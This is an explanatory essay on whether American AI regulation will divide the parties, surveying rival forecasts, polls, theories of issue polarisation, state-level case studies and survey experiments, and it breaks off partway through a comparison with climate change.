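# Will AI policy divide Americans by party? Who supports and who opposes regulation

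## The prediction that nobody would defend AI, and its rivals

Chris McGuire noted in *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that artificial intelligence (AI) policy played no part in the 2024 presidential election. In 2025, state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI-related bills, and by the end of that year the president, Congress and the states were fighting over who should write the rules. Americans already divide by party on climate change, guns and abortion, but people who follow the subject disagree about whether AI will divide them the same way.

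One prediction is that almost nobody will defend AI. On this view, Democrats and Republicans dislike the technology for different reasons, and politicians in both parties will turn against it, or at least against the companies that build it, once ordinary voters start to care. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) said that an AI running for office "would be losing in a landslide".

The main alternative prediction is polarisation, in which the two parties' voters or politicians move towards opposed positions. Some forecasters expect AI to divide people along the usual left-right line, while others expect each party to split internally. These forecasts are easy to confuse, partly because they concern different people. Voters, party leaders and legislators can each divide over AI while the other two groups do not.

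### Where the prediction came from

The prediction has no known first author. It developed piece by piece, first on internet forums about the dangers of AI and later in newspapers and policy journals.

An early piece of this prediction appears in *Likelihood of an anti-AI backlash*, a forum post, apparently from 2022, by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. Miller had asked his Twitter followers how likely a strong, organised backlash against AI was within 20 years. Of the 1,106 people who picked a likelihood, about 69 percent put it above 20 percent. That was much higher than Miller had expected, though he warned that his followers did not represent the public. In the comments on the post, he suggested that left-wing economic populists such as Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez might oppose AI over unemployment and inequality, and that religious conservatives might oppose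 it out of moral disgust at "simulated souls". But he thought these grievances made it hard to guess which party would end up against AI, and he had trouble imagining a future in which the subject stayed out of partisan politics.

The blogger Scott Alexander came closer to a cross-party forecast in February 2023, in *Grading My 2018 Predictions for 2023*. He expected a growing movement to ban or restrict AI. People who worried, as he did, about existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) would face awkward choices about allying with communists and others he would normally dislike. He gave a 60 percent chance that AI would be a smaller political issue than abortion at the start of 2028, a 20 percent chance that the two would be equally big, and a 20 percent chance that AI would be bigger.

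Three months later, Miller returned to the theme at full length in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), describing how a backlash could start. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Job losses would reach lawyers, accountants, teachers and programmers, who are educated, politically active and good at organising. Sexual uses of AI would offend groups "ranging from Christian conservatives to woke feminists". Violent misuse, such as hacked cars or assassination drones, would frighten everyone else. One reader objected that the argument about sex would also have predicted bans on the internet and video games, and that Miller had left out the enormous benefits AI promised. Miller answered that if the public came to see AI as immoral, it would stop believing in the benefits.

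By late 2025 political reporters were describing the backlash as already under way. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, described worries about AI as widespread and "without an anchor in one party". In a column carried by HeraldNet on December 31, 2025, Michelle Goldberg asked which party would speak for the Americans who abhor AI. Her examples included a Democrat on the other side, Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who had made AI a signature issue even though most people in his state were uneasy about it. McGuire went furthest, forecasting that AI would be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election.

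### The premises

The prediction depends first on each side having its own complaints about AI, and Weigel found plenty. Democrats running in the off-year elections of November 2025 attacked AI over electricity bills and demanded that companies pay for the power their data centres use. They compared chatbots that harm children to the tobacco industry of the 1990s, and they accused Republicans of giving large technology companies whatever they wanted. Critics on the right asked whether chatbots made lonely men lonelier and whether people were giving up reading. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia, objected on states' rights grounds. People on both sides worried about jobs.

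A second premise, argued by Anton Leicht in *Seductive Salience*, a 2026 essay on AI politics, is that the gains from a general-purpose technology are too spread out for anyone to credit it. They arrive as faster economic growth, better pension fund returns, or a drug that reaches the pharmacy years after a computer helped to find it. By contrast, people who lose their jobs to software know the cause, and so do their neighbours. Leicht observes that heavy use of AI by a great many people has not improved its ratings, even though chatbot users can see what they get. He calls both AI's unpopularity and the momentum towards regulation a "robust prediction".

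The last stated premise is distrust of the companies. The economist Paul Krugman, in *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, argues that the public ties AI to the "tech oligarchs" who promote it and expects it to concentrate wealth at the top. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, told The Atlantic, for *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), that many Americans, judging by the past 20 years of technology, doubt they will be among the winners. Krugman's explanation fits the left better than the right, since he excludes "the MAGA faithful" from the large majority that wants government to reduce inequality. Conservative distrust has other sources. Some dates from the years when conservatives believed that social media companies were suppressing them. Some is newer. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Weigel that President Trump's main adviser on AI represented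 large technology companies whose interests were "fundamentally misaligned with the base".

Even if all of this is true, the conclusion also depends on voters caring enough to make politicians act. Political scientists use the term "salience" for how much an issue matters to voters compared with other issues. An industry that most people mildly dislike can do well for decades if nobody chooses a candidate on that basis.

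AI has had powerful defenders throughout, even if it has few friends among voters. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold money from them. The order pursued preemption, meaning a federal rule that overrides state laws or forbids states to pass them, and its supporters wanted the same from Congress. The industry also has its own super PAC, Leading the Future. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on US campaigns but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. Its backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Leading the Future's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that somebody will control this technology, and that Americans should prefer that it be the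 United States and not China. That argument could appeal to voters of either party.

A broad coalition against something may also split when its members have to say what they are for. In 2025 nearly all senators of both parties rejected a moratorium on state AI laws. In AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Amba Kak, who co-directs a research institute critical of the industry, called the alliance behind that result broader and more diverse than any before it. She said its members could easily agree on what they did not want, but that what they did want was "the harder question". Leicht makes the same point less kindly, saying that Nashville musicians and listeners to a right-wing podcast could all oppose a moratorium without sharing any view of how the law should treat a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time). So the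 prediction could be right about votes to block what the industry wants but wrong about votes to impose rules on it.

### Forecasts that the parties will take opposite sides

The simplest rival forecast is that AI policy will follow the existing left-right divide, with Republicans as the party of rapid AI development ("accelerationists") and Democrats as the party of safety and regulation. Versions of this forecast circulate on the forums where the no-defenders idea began. In one, the winners from automation are business owners and manual workers, who lean Republican, and the losers are students and office workers, who lean Democratic, so each party need only follow its own voters. Another is based on prominent AI investors' alignment with the right, which makes the left the natural home for their opponents.

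Leicht made the most careful version of this forecast in the summer of 2025, shortly after the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. In *AI & Jobs*, he acknowledged that either party could in theory turn against AI, but gave four reasons why Democrats were more likely to.

- An attack on AI suits Democrats who already campaign against large corporations, and it lets them say that Republicans have sold workers out to technology companies.
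- Republicans govern, and a party in power gains little by running against developments over which it presides. Turning on AI would also break up an alliance between the tech right (investors, founders and officials allied with Republicans who favour fast AI development and few rules) and the rest of Trump's movement, and would cost the party donations.
- AI threatens office work more than manual work and junior staff more than senior staff. The people most exposed are therefore young and urban, and they vote Democratic.
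- Republicans have a positive story available, in which the country loses some desk jobs and gains construction and factory jobs in Republican states.

The third reason is weaker than it looks, as Leicht partly concedes, because anxiety about losing a job moves voters more than actual job losses do, and that anxiety may not follow the statistics. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a preprint based on a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, argues that whether a party can use AI for its own gain depends on whom the public thinks the technology helps and hurts. If warehouse workers and truck drivers come to see themselves as the losers, Leicht's account of which voters are exposed will no longer explain the parties' incentives.

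A narrower forecast of a party divide concerns campaigns' use of AI. *How AI Could Drive the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that Republicans would adopt AI for personalised messages, persuasion and strategy faster than Democrats, and that the gap would widen until one side was the predominant user. This forecast doesn't directly address regulation, since a party could rely on AI in its campaigns and still vote to restrict it.

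People who expected a left-right split disagreed about its direction. Odd anon, a pseudonymous writer on a forum for people concerned with large-scale risks, concluded from two 2023 polls that fear of AI as a threat to humanity was more common on the right, since Trump voters and Republicans were more worried than Biden voters and Democrats. The writer thought this would cause trouble because the left held academia, the media and the large technology companies. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, but it also shows that predicting AI will join the culture war is not enough to predict which side the critics will be on.

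In an undated article, *Washington's new AI push could be derailed by old social media fights*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a libertarian think tank, predicted that the left and the right would attack AI for different reasons. The left would call it "hopelessly biased and discriminatory", and the right would call it another "woke" plot against conservatives. He wrote that the social media culture wars were "about to morph into the AI culture wars". Under this forecast, both parties may be angry at the same companies and still fail to pass a law, because each objects to the remedy the other wants. For example, some legislators see a rule that makes a chatbot avoid offensive answers as protection, while others see it as censorship.

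Social media is a less certain precedent than Thierer suggests. Senate Democrats and Republicans have co-sponsored bills on children's online safety, and at least one early writer on AI politics cited social media as an example of a prominent issue that was not particularly partisan.

That writer's forum post, *Trying for Five Minutes on AI Strategy*, warned that AI safety must not become a partisan issue like climate change. Neither party was saying much about AI at the time. Early in 2020 a reader asked whether the writer still thought a party split could be avoided. The writer responded by discussing Andrew Yang, who had just ended his campaign for the Democratic presidential nomination. The writer reasoned that parties tend to take opposite stances, so if one takes up an issue first, the other adopts the contrary position and its voters follow. Had Yang won the nomination and campaigned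 on the dangers of AI, Trump might have taken the other side, and Trump's supporters would have learned to doubt that the dangers were real.

The reader thought the split had a more basic cause, which was that slowing AI down would hurt companies and people who benefit from it, and they would fight back politically. Parties are coalitions in which each group supports the others' aims in return for support for its own. Joining one is much easier than building a new one, and when one side of a dispute joins a party, its opponents have a reason to join the other. On this account, Yang's silence would only have postponed the split, while on the first it might have prevented it. The author noticed that neither account fit well with the fact that the leading AI companies had publicly accepted many of the concerns about safety, which oil companies had not done with climate change.

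### Forecasts that each party will split

Other forecasters expect the main conflict to be within the parties. In *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026) argue that the conflict is better described as populism against institutionalism than as left against right. They write that Trump had made the Republicans the party of populism while the Democrats had come to defend established institutions, but that Trump's executive order on state laws then served "economic elites" at the expense of the consumers whom populists claim to protect. Progressives and Trump voters are already on the same side in local fights over data centres, and Sanders and Schneier think this opposition could grow into a national movement that divides Trump's coalition.

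The political scientist Kyle Saunders explains the history behind that idea in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*. He argues that over six decades American voters sorted themselves, moving to the party that matched views they already held. Sorting makes the parties more different even if nobody's opinions change. By 2024 the parties divided "cosmopolitans" from "populists", and education predicted a voter's side better than income, race or religion did. But the sorting was incomplete. The Democrats still have a populist wing of working-class voters and supporters of Senator Bernie Sanders, and such leftover divisions could matter on AI.

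Both parties showed signs of an internal split over AI. AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* reports that two Democratic governors, Gavin Newsom of California and Kathy Hochul of New York, signed AI oversight laws but derailed stronger measures under pressure from technology donors. Among the politicians who voiced alarm were the Democratic senators Chris Murphy and Elizabeth Warren and two Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley and Governor Spencer Cox of Utah. The critics lacked a high-profile champion. GZERO Media raised the possibility that a "political entrepreneur" would make AI a personal cause and use it to dominate one of the parties, as Trump did with trade. AI could then become a partisan issue.

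In *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington*, Bruce Mehlman and Matt Perault (2024) proposed another dividing line, between "regulation optimists," who trust government to write good rules, and "regulation skeptics," who expect rules to protect big companies from small competitors. They argued that AI had opened a fourth phase of internet politics, defined by this split. In the first phase, both parties admired the technology companies. In the second, left and right disagreed over rules such as net neutrality. In the third, populists from both parties allied against the largest firms. Their examples of the fourth phase are unlikely pairings. Andreessen Horowitz and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group with which it rarely agrees, gave the British Parliament similar warnings about large AI firms capturing their regulators. Senators Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and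 John Thune, a Republican, wrote an AI bill together despite disagreeing about app stores.

Perault later became head of AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, which holds the position the article calls scepticism. The evidence for this forecast comes from lobbyists, think tanks and legislators when few voters were paying attention, so it cannot show whether the pairings would last once more voters took an interest. Leicht's later essay suggests that they might not. He argues that when an issue becomes salient, politicians attach it to whatever they were already campaigning about. Bernie Sanders, long an opponent of corporate power, comes to advocate pausing AI, and Hawley, long an opponent of large technology companies, comes to criticise AI laboratories. Both now oppose the industry, which is consistent with the no-defenders prediction, but each does so through a cause that the other party's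 voters may reject.

### What a gap between the parties does and does not mean

Pollsters often measure division by the partisan gap, which is the percentage of Democrats who hold a view minus the percentage of Republicans who do, in percentage points. Some invented numbers illustrate why this measure can mislead.

Suppose that 80 percent of Democrats and 60 percent of Republicans support a law requiring safety tests for AI, and that everyone else opposes it. Majorities of both parties want the law despite the 20-point gap, so a Republican legislator who votes for it is doing what most Republican voters want. Now suppose that only 30 percent of Republicans support it. The gap is 50 points and the majorities are on opposite sides, so the same vote goes against the wishes of seven in ten Republican voters. If the parties are equal in size, overall support is 70 percent in the first case and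 55 percent in the second, so a headline saying that most Americans favour the law would be true in both cases.

A single poll cannot show polarisation either, because polarisation is a change over time. If support rose over the past year from 65 to 80 percent among Democrats and from 45 to 60 percent among Republicans, the gap stayed at 20 points. If support instead stayed at 80 percent among Democrats and fell from 60 to 30 percent among Republicans, the gap grew from 20 to 50 points and the parties polarised.

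Sorting can produce a similar picture without anyone changing their mind about AI. In the first set of numbers, with 100 voters in each party, 80 Democrats and 60 Republicans support the law. If ten Republicans who support it become Democrats and ten Democrats who oppose it become Republicans, the parties will have 90 and 50 supporters, and the gap will double to 40 points.

In a third case the parties agree completely, with 75 percent support in each, but only one voter in a hundred would choose a candidate because of AI. In a district of 300,000 voters, that is 3,000 people. If they divide like everyone else, 2,250 favour the law and 750 oppose it, so a candidate who backs it gains a net 1,500 votes, or half of one percent of the electorate. A legislator could easily decide that a large donor or a party leader matters more. The forum post *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial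 for AI outcomes* places the United States near this case, with AI widely disliked but a very low priority for voters. McGuire, though confident about 2028, acknowledged that AI did not appear in Gallup's latest list of the issues voters considered most important.

### How to tell the forecasts apart

Polls alone will not show which forecast is right. Majorities for regulation in both parties would fit the no-defenders prediction, but they would equally fit a split inside each party between leaders who side with the industry and voters who do not. Leaders' statements help to distinguish the two, as do roll-call votes, which record how each legislator voted, if votes to block preemption are counted separately from votes to impose new rules. Timing also matters because several of the forecasts describe only what happens after AI becomes a more prominent issue. The table shows what each forecast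 implies.

| Forecast | Polls | Party leaders | Roll-call votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody defends AI | Majorities of both parties want limits, and still do as salience rises | Leaders of both parties criticise the industry | Large majorities of both parties oppose preemption and support new rules |
| AI joins the left-right divide | The gap widens with salience until majorities disagree | Democrats campaign against AI; Republicans defend it | Most Democrats vote for rules and most Republicans against |
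| Social media fights carry over | Both parties distrust AI, for opposite reasons | The left complains of discrimination, the right of "woke" AI | Bills on bias and content divide the parties; other AI bills may not |
| One party moves first | The gap opens after a prominent politician takes up AI risk | The other party's leaders take the contrary side | Cross-party votes give way to party-line votes |
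| Each party splits inside | Differences within each party are larger than the gap between them | Populists in both parties confront leaders closer to the industry | Both parties divide, and mixed coalitions decide the result |

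## How a new issue becomes partisan

What political scientists know about how issues come to divide the parties comes mostly from older disputes, especially over civil rights. The usual account has four steps. First, leaders of one party take a side on a question that had not divided the parties, and leaders of the other often take the opposite side. Second, voters who trust those leaders follow them. Third, people come to see the question as part of a larger issue on which the public already trusts one party more. Fourth, interest groups join one party's coalition or the other's, and a party that has accepted their support has difficulty changing its position. Issues rarely follow these steps so neatly, and scholars disagree about which one usually comes first.

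### Leaders, voters and groups

Most people don't have time to study legislation, so they rely on elite cues, which are signals from their party's leaders or media about which side to take. A Republican who has never thought about whether states should regulate AI may learn that Trump wants to stop them and conclude that he is probably right.

John Zaller gave the standard account of this process in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes someone's opinion only if that person notices and accepts it. People who follow politics closely notice more messages, but they are also better at recognising those from the other side, which they reject. When a pollster asks a question, people answer with whatever considerations come to mind.

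The model implies that the best-informed voters in both parties tend to share their leaders' view when the leaders agree, and move furthest apart when the leaders disagree. Zaller found both patterns in opinion on the Vietnam War. Well-informed liberals and conservatives alike supported the war at first, and many of the liberals abandoned it after prominent politicians turned against it. If opinion on AI polarises in the same way, a gap should open first among people who follow politics closely, and polls of the whole public would show it later.

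Cues do not always work. *Who Gets to Come In?* (2025), a paper on immigration opinion, cites research by Martin Gilens and Naomi Murakawa suggesting that cues work best when an issue is complex, when people know or care little about it, and when the cue resembles what they already believe. AI is complex, and most people know little about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 24 percent of respondents in a late-2024 survey of Americans, Germans and Italians knew that chatbots work by prediction.

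In 2013, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus reported experiments on oil drilling and the DREAM Act, a bill for immigrants who had come to the country as children. Participants moved towards their own party's stance only when the experiment presented the parties as polarised, according to the summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026). A dispute between a few senators may therefore have little effect on voters until they see it as a dispute between the parties.

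*Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, traces how race became a partisan issue in American politics. In the 1950s the two parties did not differ clearly on civil rights, and a larger share of Republicans than of Democrats in Congress voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1964. But President Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat, signed the act, and Senator Barry Goldwater, his Republican opponent in that year's election, had voted against it. In Carmines and Stimson's account, politicians moved first and party activists followed. Ordinary voters then noticed the difference and, over many years, changed their opinions or their party to match. Carmines and Stimson stressed that this is rare, since most new issues fade or remain the concern of specialists.

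Eric Schickler disputed that national leaders moved first, arguing in *Racial Realignment* (2016) that labour unions, Black voters and state parties in the North had been pulling the Democrats towards civil rights since the 1930s. David Karol also emphasised organised groups in *Party Position Change in American Politics* (2009), and showed that politicians often reverse their positions to keep or win a group's support.

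The forum debate over Andrew Yang's campaign involved the same disagreement about whether leaders or groups make an issue partisan. A single president can divide the public on AI within a few years if leaders start the process. If groups start it, a better guide to the split is which investors, unions and churches already belong to each party.

Some evidence suggests that the change of president in January 2025 affected how partisans view AI. *Support for AI Development* (2024), which tracks opinion with automated daily polls, found that Republicans' average support for AI development overtook Democrats' in December 2024, a month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress, and then stayed ahead. It suggests that people may support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. Axios (2026) reported a similar shift in its annual poll on company reputations.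 OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, and the gap also widened for Nvidia and Meta.

The timing fits Zaller's account but doesn't prove it. Technology executives also became visible allies of Trump in those years, and Democrats may have been reacting to the executives' conduct more than to what Democratic leaders said. If the gap depends on which party holds power, as the analysis of the daily polls suggests, it should shrink or reverse when a Democrat next becomes president. Neither series measures support for regulation, and a voter who admires OpenAI may still want a law that restrains it.

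### Which party owns AI?

Issue ownership is the public's habit of associating an issue with one party or trusting that party more on it. John Petrocik developed the theory in a 1996 article on presidential campaigns. He argued that candidates try to focus the election on problems that voters already think their party handles better, such as social welfare for Democrats and crime for Republicans, and do not try very hard to change voters' minds about policy. This kind of ownership lasts for decades because it reflects whom each party represents. But Petrocik also described a temporary "lease", which the opposition gains when the party in government handles something badly.

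Voters did not clearly favor either party on AI in 2026. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported that in an April Fox News poll, 51 percent of registered voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent chose Republicans, a difference within the margin of error. The September polls gave conflicting results. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described a small Republican lead on AI in a New York Times/Siena poll, the only good news for Republicans in that poll. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* gave Democrats a "significant advantage", and at the end of the month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on AI.

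In Navigator Research's October survey, *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), slightly more people trusted Democrats than Republicans on AI, but many were unsure or trusted neither party. In the Fox poll, by contrast, 97 percent picked a party. A majority in the Navigator survey also disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, so the Democrats' advantage may depend on his record.

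Voters divide much more by party when a question names politicians. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) asked 1,330 adults whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have done a better or worse job than Trump in eight policy areas. On AI regulation, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said better. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, and 24 percent of respondents answered "about the same", the highest share for any area. Annenberg took this as a sign that AI was relatively nonpartisan. However, the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were only about ten points larger. The parties disagreed sharply about who would handle AI regulation better even though majorities of both said in the same survey that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

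Which party gains ownership of the issue may depend on the subject that voters come to associate with AI. An argument about layoffs would favour the party that voters trust on workers' rights, and an argument about military competition with China would favour the party they trust on defence. Voters already disagree about AI's economic effects. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey study since published in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, sorted respondents into four groups by what they expected AI to do to jobs, prices and products, according to Dolan (2026) in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*. People who saw a threat wanted policies to slow or stop job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education. These beliefs were correlated with party preferences, although one survey cannot show whether people took them from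 their party's leaders.

### Four triggers in state legislatures

State legislators voted on AI before either national party had much to say about it. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied laws that states passed between 2019 and 2022 to find out why only some divided the parties. They looked at four features of a bill, which they call partisan triggers.

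- The problem definition is what legislators say is wrong. They may object that nobody can see how an algorithm reaches its decisions, which has no party history, or that it treats Black applicants unfairly, which has a long one.
- The policy tool is what the law requires. A duty to tell people about AI asks little of anyone, while a new regulator revives the argument over the size of government.
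- The stakeholders are the people and organisations that testify and lobby. Legislators may see a civil rights group or a trade association as belonging to one side, and a professor as neutral.
- The policy subsystem is the established field to which a bill belongs, such as insurance or criminal justice, with its own committees, lobbyists and old quarrels.

AI is useful in so many fields that a bill about it can often fit more than one. Jacobson and colleagues use "subsystem shopping" to mean choosing the field where a proposal will meet the least resistance. In the more familiar "venue shopping", advocates choose between institutions such as a court, an agency and a legislature. With subsystem shopping, the institution may stay the same, but advocates recast a bill about police cameras as one about schools or privacy.

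In December 2021 the researchers emailed 7,355 state legislators. By early 2022, 129 legislative offices in 44 states had answered, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but only 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part.

Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to general questions. Sixty-five percent of those who responded thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. Asked to choose between AI's benefits for innovation and its social and ethical risks, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans called the risks a major concern. Democrats and Republicans were equally likely to support a law requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, although only 45 percent of the whole sample did.

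The differences appeared on the question of who should be in charge. Sixty-seven percent of Democrats chose formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Another 53 percent of Republicans wanted the government to monitor AI without formally regulating it, and 8 percent wanted companies to regulate themselves. Republicans also gave more weight to the views of private companies and were about 31 points less likely to support expanding the government's AI expertise.

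The gap between the parties also depended on how AI was used. Fifty-one percent of Democrats but only 18 percent of Republicans thought the risks of AI in policing outweighed the benefits, and for autonomous weapons the figures were 65 and 29 percent. The parties hardly differed on self-driving cars and online recommendations. The researchers found that the main pattern behind all the answers was a trade-off between innovation on one side and ethics and regulation on the other, and that a legislator's party did little to predict where he or she stood on it.

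The agreement in this survey deserves some caution because the sample was small. If everyone answered, it included about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a real gap of 15 points could easily go undetected. The 29-point gap on formal regulation is large enough to take seriously, though its exact size is uncertain.

### Four cases

Idaho's 2019 law covered pretrial risk assessment tools, software that estimates whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime if released before trial. The original bill required proof that these tools were free of bias. One Republican representative replied that the tools did not consider race or nationality. A spokesman for Idaho's criminal defence lawyers called the bias theoretical and said the existing money bail system was the real injustice.

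The sponsor, Representative Chaney, also a Republican, then changed the argument. He said that nobody could tell how much weight a tool gave to each factor, and that "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". The bill narrowly passed committee. An amendment removed the requirement about bias, leaving a bill that gave the public access to the documents behind the tools, with no exception for trade secrets. The Republican-dominated legislature passed it unanimously.

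Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, was central to drafting the bill. AI threatened the group's members, who lose business when judges rely on risk scores to release people without bail. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union described a lawsuit over an algorithm that Idaho had used in Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes. That example interested legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about how government uses computers.

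Illinois passed two laws on AI in hiring. The first, in 2019, required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse video interviews. It went through committee without debate and passed with votes from both parties. In 2021 an amendment required companies to report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires to the state if they let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview. The amendment had no enforcement provisions, and Representative Wheeler, a Republican, defended it as "dipping our toe in the water". A small bloc of Republicans still voted against it. Some legislators considered even a reporting duty too much for small businesses.

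A 2021 Colorado law required insurers that set prices using algorithms and outside data to test their systems for discrimination against protected groups and report the results. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or demanded major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice organisations supported it. No academics testified. The debate was mainly about how common racial discrimination in insurance was and whether the market or the government should correct it. The bill passed on a party-line vote.

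A year later Colorado restricted facial recognition. The law temporarily barred police and public schools from acquiring more of the technology, set interim rules and created a group to write permanent ones. Six academics spoke or wrote in favour, and a representative of the state's police chiefs supported a pause. Only two opponents testified, one from a security industry association and one from Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience. Racial bias was one of several concerns raised. Some Republicans voted for the bill, including legislators who had vocally opposed the insurance law.

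Strictness alone did not determine whether the two Colorado laws divided the parties, because a ban on purchases is stricter than a duty to test and report. The bills differed in who testified and which policy debate they fit. A bill covering both schools and police did not fit the usual argument about crime, and the companies that made the technology had few allies.

Another explanation also fits the cases. Idaho's law and Colorado's facial recognition law restrained government, which conservatives often want to do, while the two bills that divided the parties placed duties on private business. Race was also central to both of those bills. Four cases are too few to separate these influences.

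Jacobson and colleagues also question how deep the early agreement was. Democrats may have accepted a weak notification rule as a first step, and Republicans to head off a stronger one. In Illinois, Representative Flowers, a Democrat, warned that notification might do nothing about discrimination while giving employers cover to use AI. A near-unanimous vote on a mild bill is therefore poor evidence of how the parties would vote on stricter rules.

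Studying only enacted laws further limits the findings. It excludes bills that failed because the parties could not agree, which would be the clearest examples of polarisation. The researchers defend this choice by arguing that enacted laws leave fuller records of hearings and votes. One party also controlled the legislature in each of the three states, so the cases do not show what happens when a bill needs votes from both parties to pass. All the cases predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

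Researchers surveyed local officials before and after that release, in 2022 and 2023. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and more consistently, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys. So greater attention to AI seems to have brought the parties' officials closer together at first.

Jacobson and colleagues still expect more conflict. AI developers have learned to coordinate their lobbying, and industries that AI disrupts will adapt or disappear, which would remove allies like Idaho's bail insurers. AI's risks will also feel more specific, and specific harms are easier to connect with an issue that one party owns. The researchers do not consider this outcome inevitable, because they attribute the early cooperation to advocates' choices rather than to anything special about AI.

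### Experiments with cues

Experiments can test part of this process directly. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,200 Americans, published in January 2026 for the Institute for Family Studies, which campaigns against preemption. The researchers presented each respondent with a congressional candidate with a randomly chosen party and position, then asked whether that position would make them more or less likely to vote for the candidate.

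Trump and Harris voters both rewarded candidates who wanted AI companies to be liable for harm to children. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, a Republican candidate who backed preemption lost support among voters of both parties. In the states where Trump did worst, Republican voters favoured Republican candidates who backed it. This suggests that no clear cue from the national party had yet reached these voters, since Republicans in the reddest states should have been the least likely to resist one. Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people often misjudge what would change their vote, so the direction of these effects is more trustworthy than their size.

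Battiston and colleagues tested political arguments about automation and AI without a party label. Just before the 2024 U.S. presidential election, they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read a statement by an invented politician, and the rest read none. In one version, the politician promised new jobs from automation and AI. In another, the politician predicted job losses and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Respondents then said whether politicians should intervene and whether they would sign one of three Change.org petitions, each matching one of the statements.

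| Statement | Change in demand for government intervention | Change in willingness to sign any petition |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Down 2.6 points | Down 3 points |
| Balanced | Up 4.0 points | Down 3.5 points |
| Pessimistic | Up 6.7 points | No significant change |

The arguments changed people's opinions but did not make them more willing to act. They mainly affected people who had started with the opposite view, and among those who chose a petition, they shifted choices towards the balanced one. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI a divisive cause, which could explain why few had tried. However, they measured polarisation by how popular the optimistic and pessimistic petitions were relative to the balanced one, not by the distance between Democrats and Republicans. The effects on policy preferences had also disappeared in a follow-up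 survey about two months later. Unlike the experiment, a real campaign would repeat its message for months and attach a party to it.

Party cues can also change how people respond to AI. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans discuss an economic misconception with ChatGPT. Some first read a short message saying that the chatbot was biased against their party. The message made ChatGPT 28 percent less persuasive to them, and they argued back more in the transcripts. The result concerns trust in a chatbot, though, and someone who distrusts ChatGPT could favour regulating it or just stop using it.

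None of these experiments tested how people react to learning that their own party's leaders support or oppose a particular AI law. The closest evidence comes from other policies, and it is mixed. Earlier experiments with invented news often found that such cues had strong effects, but Rasmus Skytte's *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (2025) found that cues in real news coverage barely changed most people's views. Real articles usually contain more information about the policy itself, and Tappin and McKay's *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (2026) tested whether that explains the difference. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people who received clear information about a policy relied less on their party, while encouragement to think harder had no measurable effect. This suggests that party cues would have less influence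 on opinions about a simple proposal, such as liability for chatbots that harm children, than on opinions about technical rules for testing frontier models.

### Climate change and genetically modified food

People who hope to keep AI out of party politics usually cite climate change as a warning. It did not begin as a partisan issue. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988, and in 1992 he signed the first United Nations climate treaty. In the late 1990s, about half of the voters in each party told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, as Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright showed in *A Widening Gap*, that share had risen to about three-quarters among Democrats and fallen to about two-fifths among Republicans.

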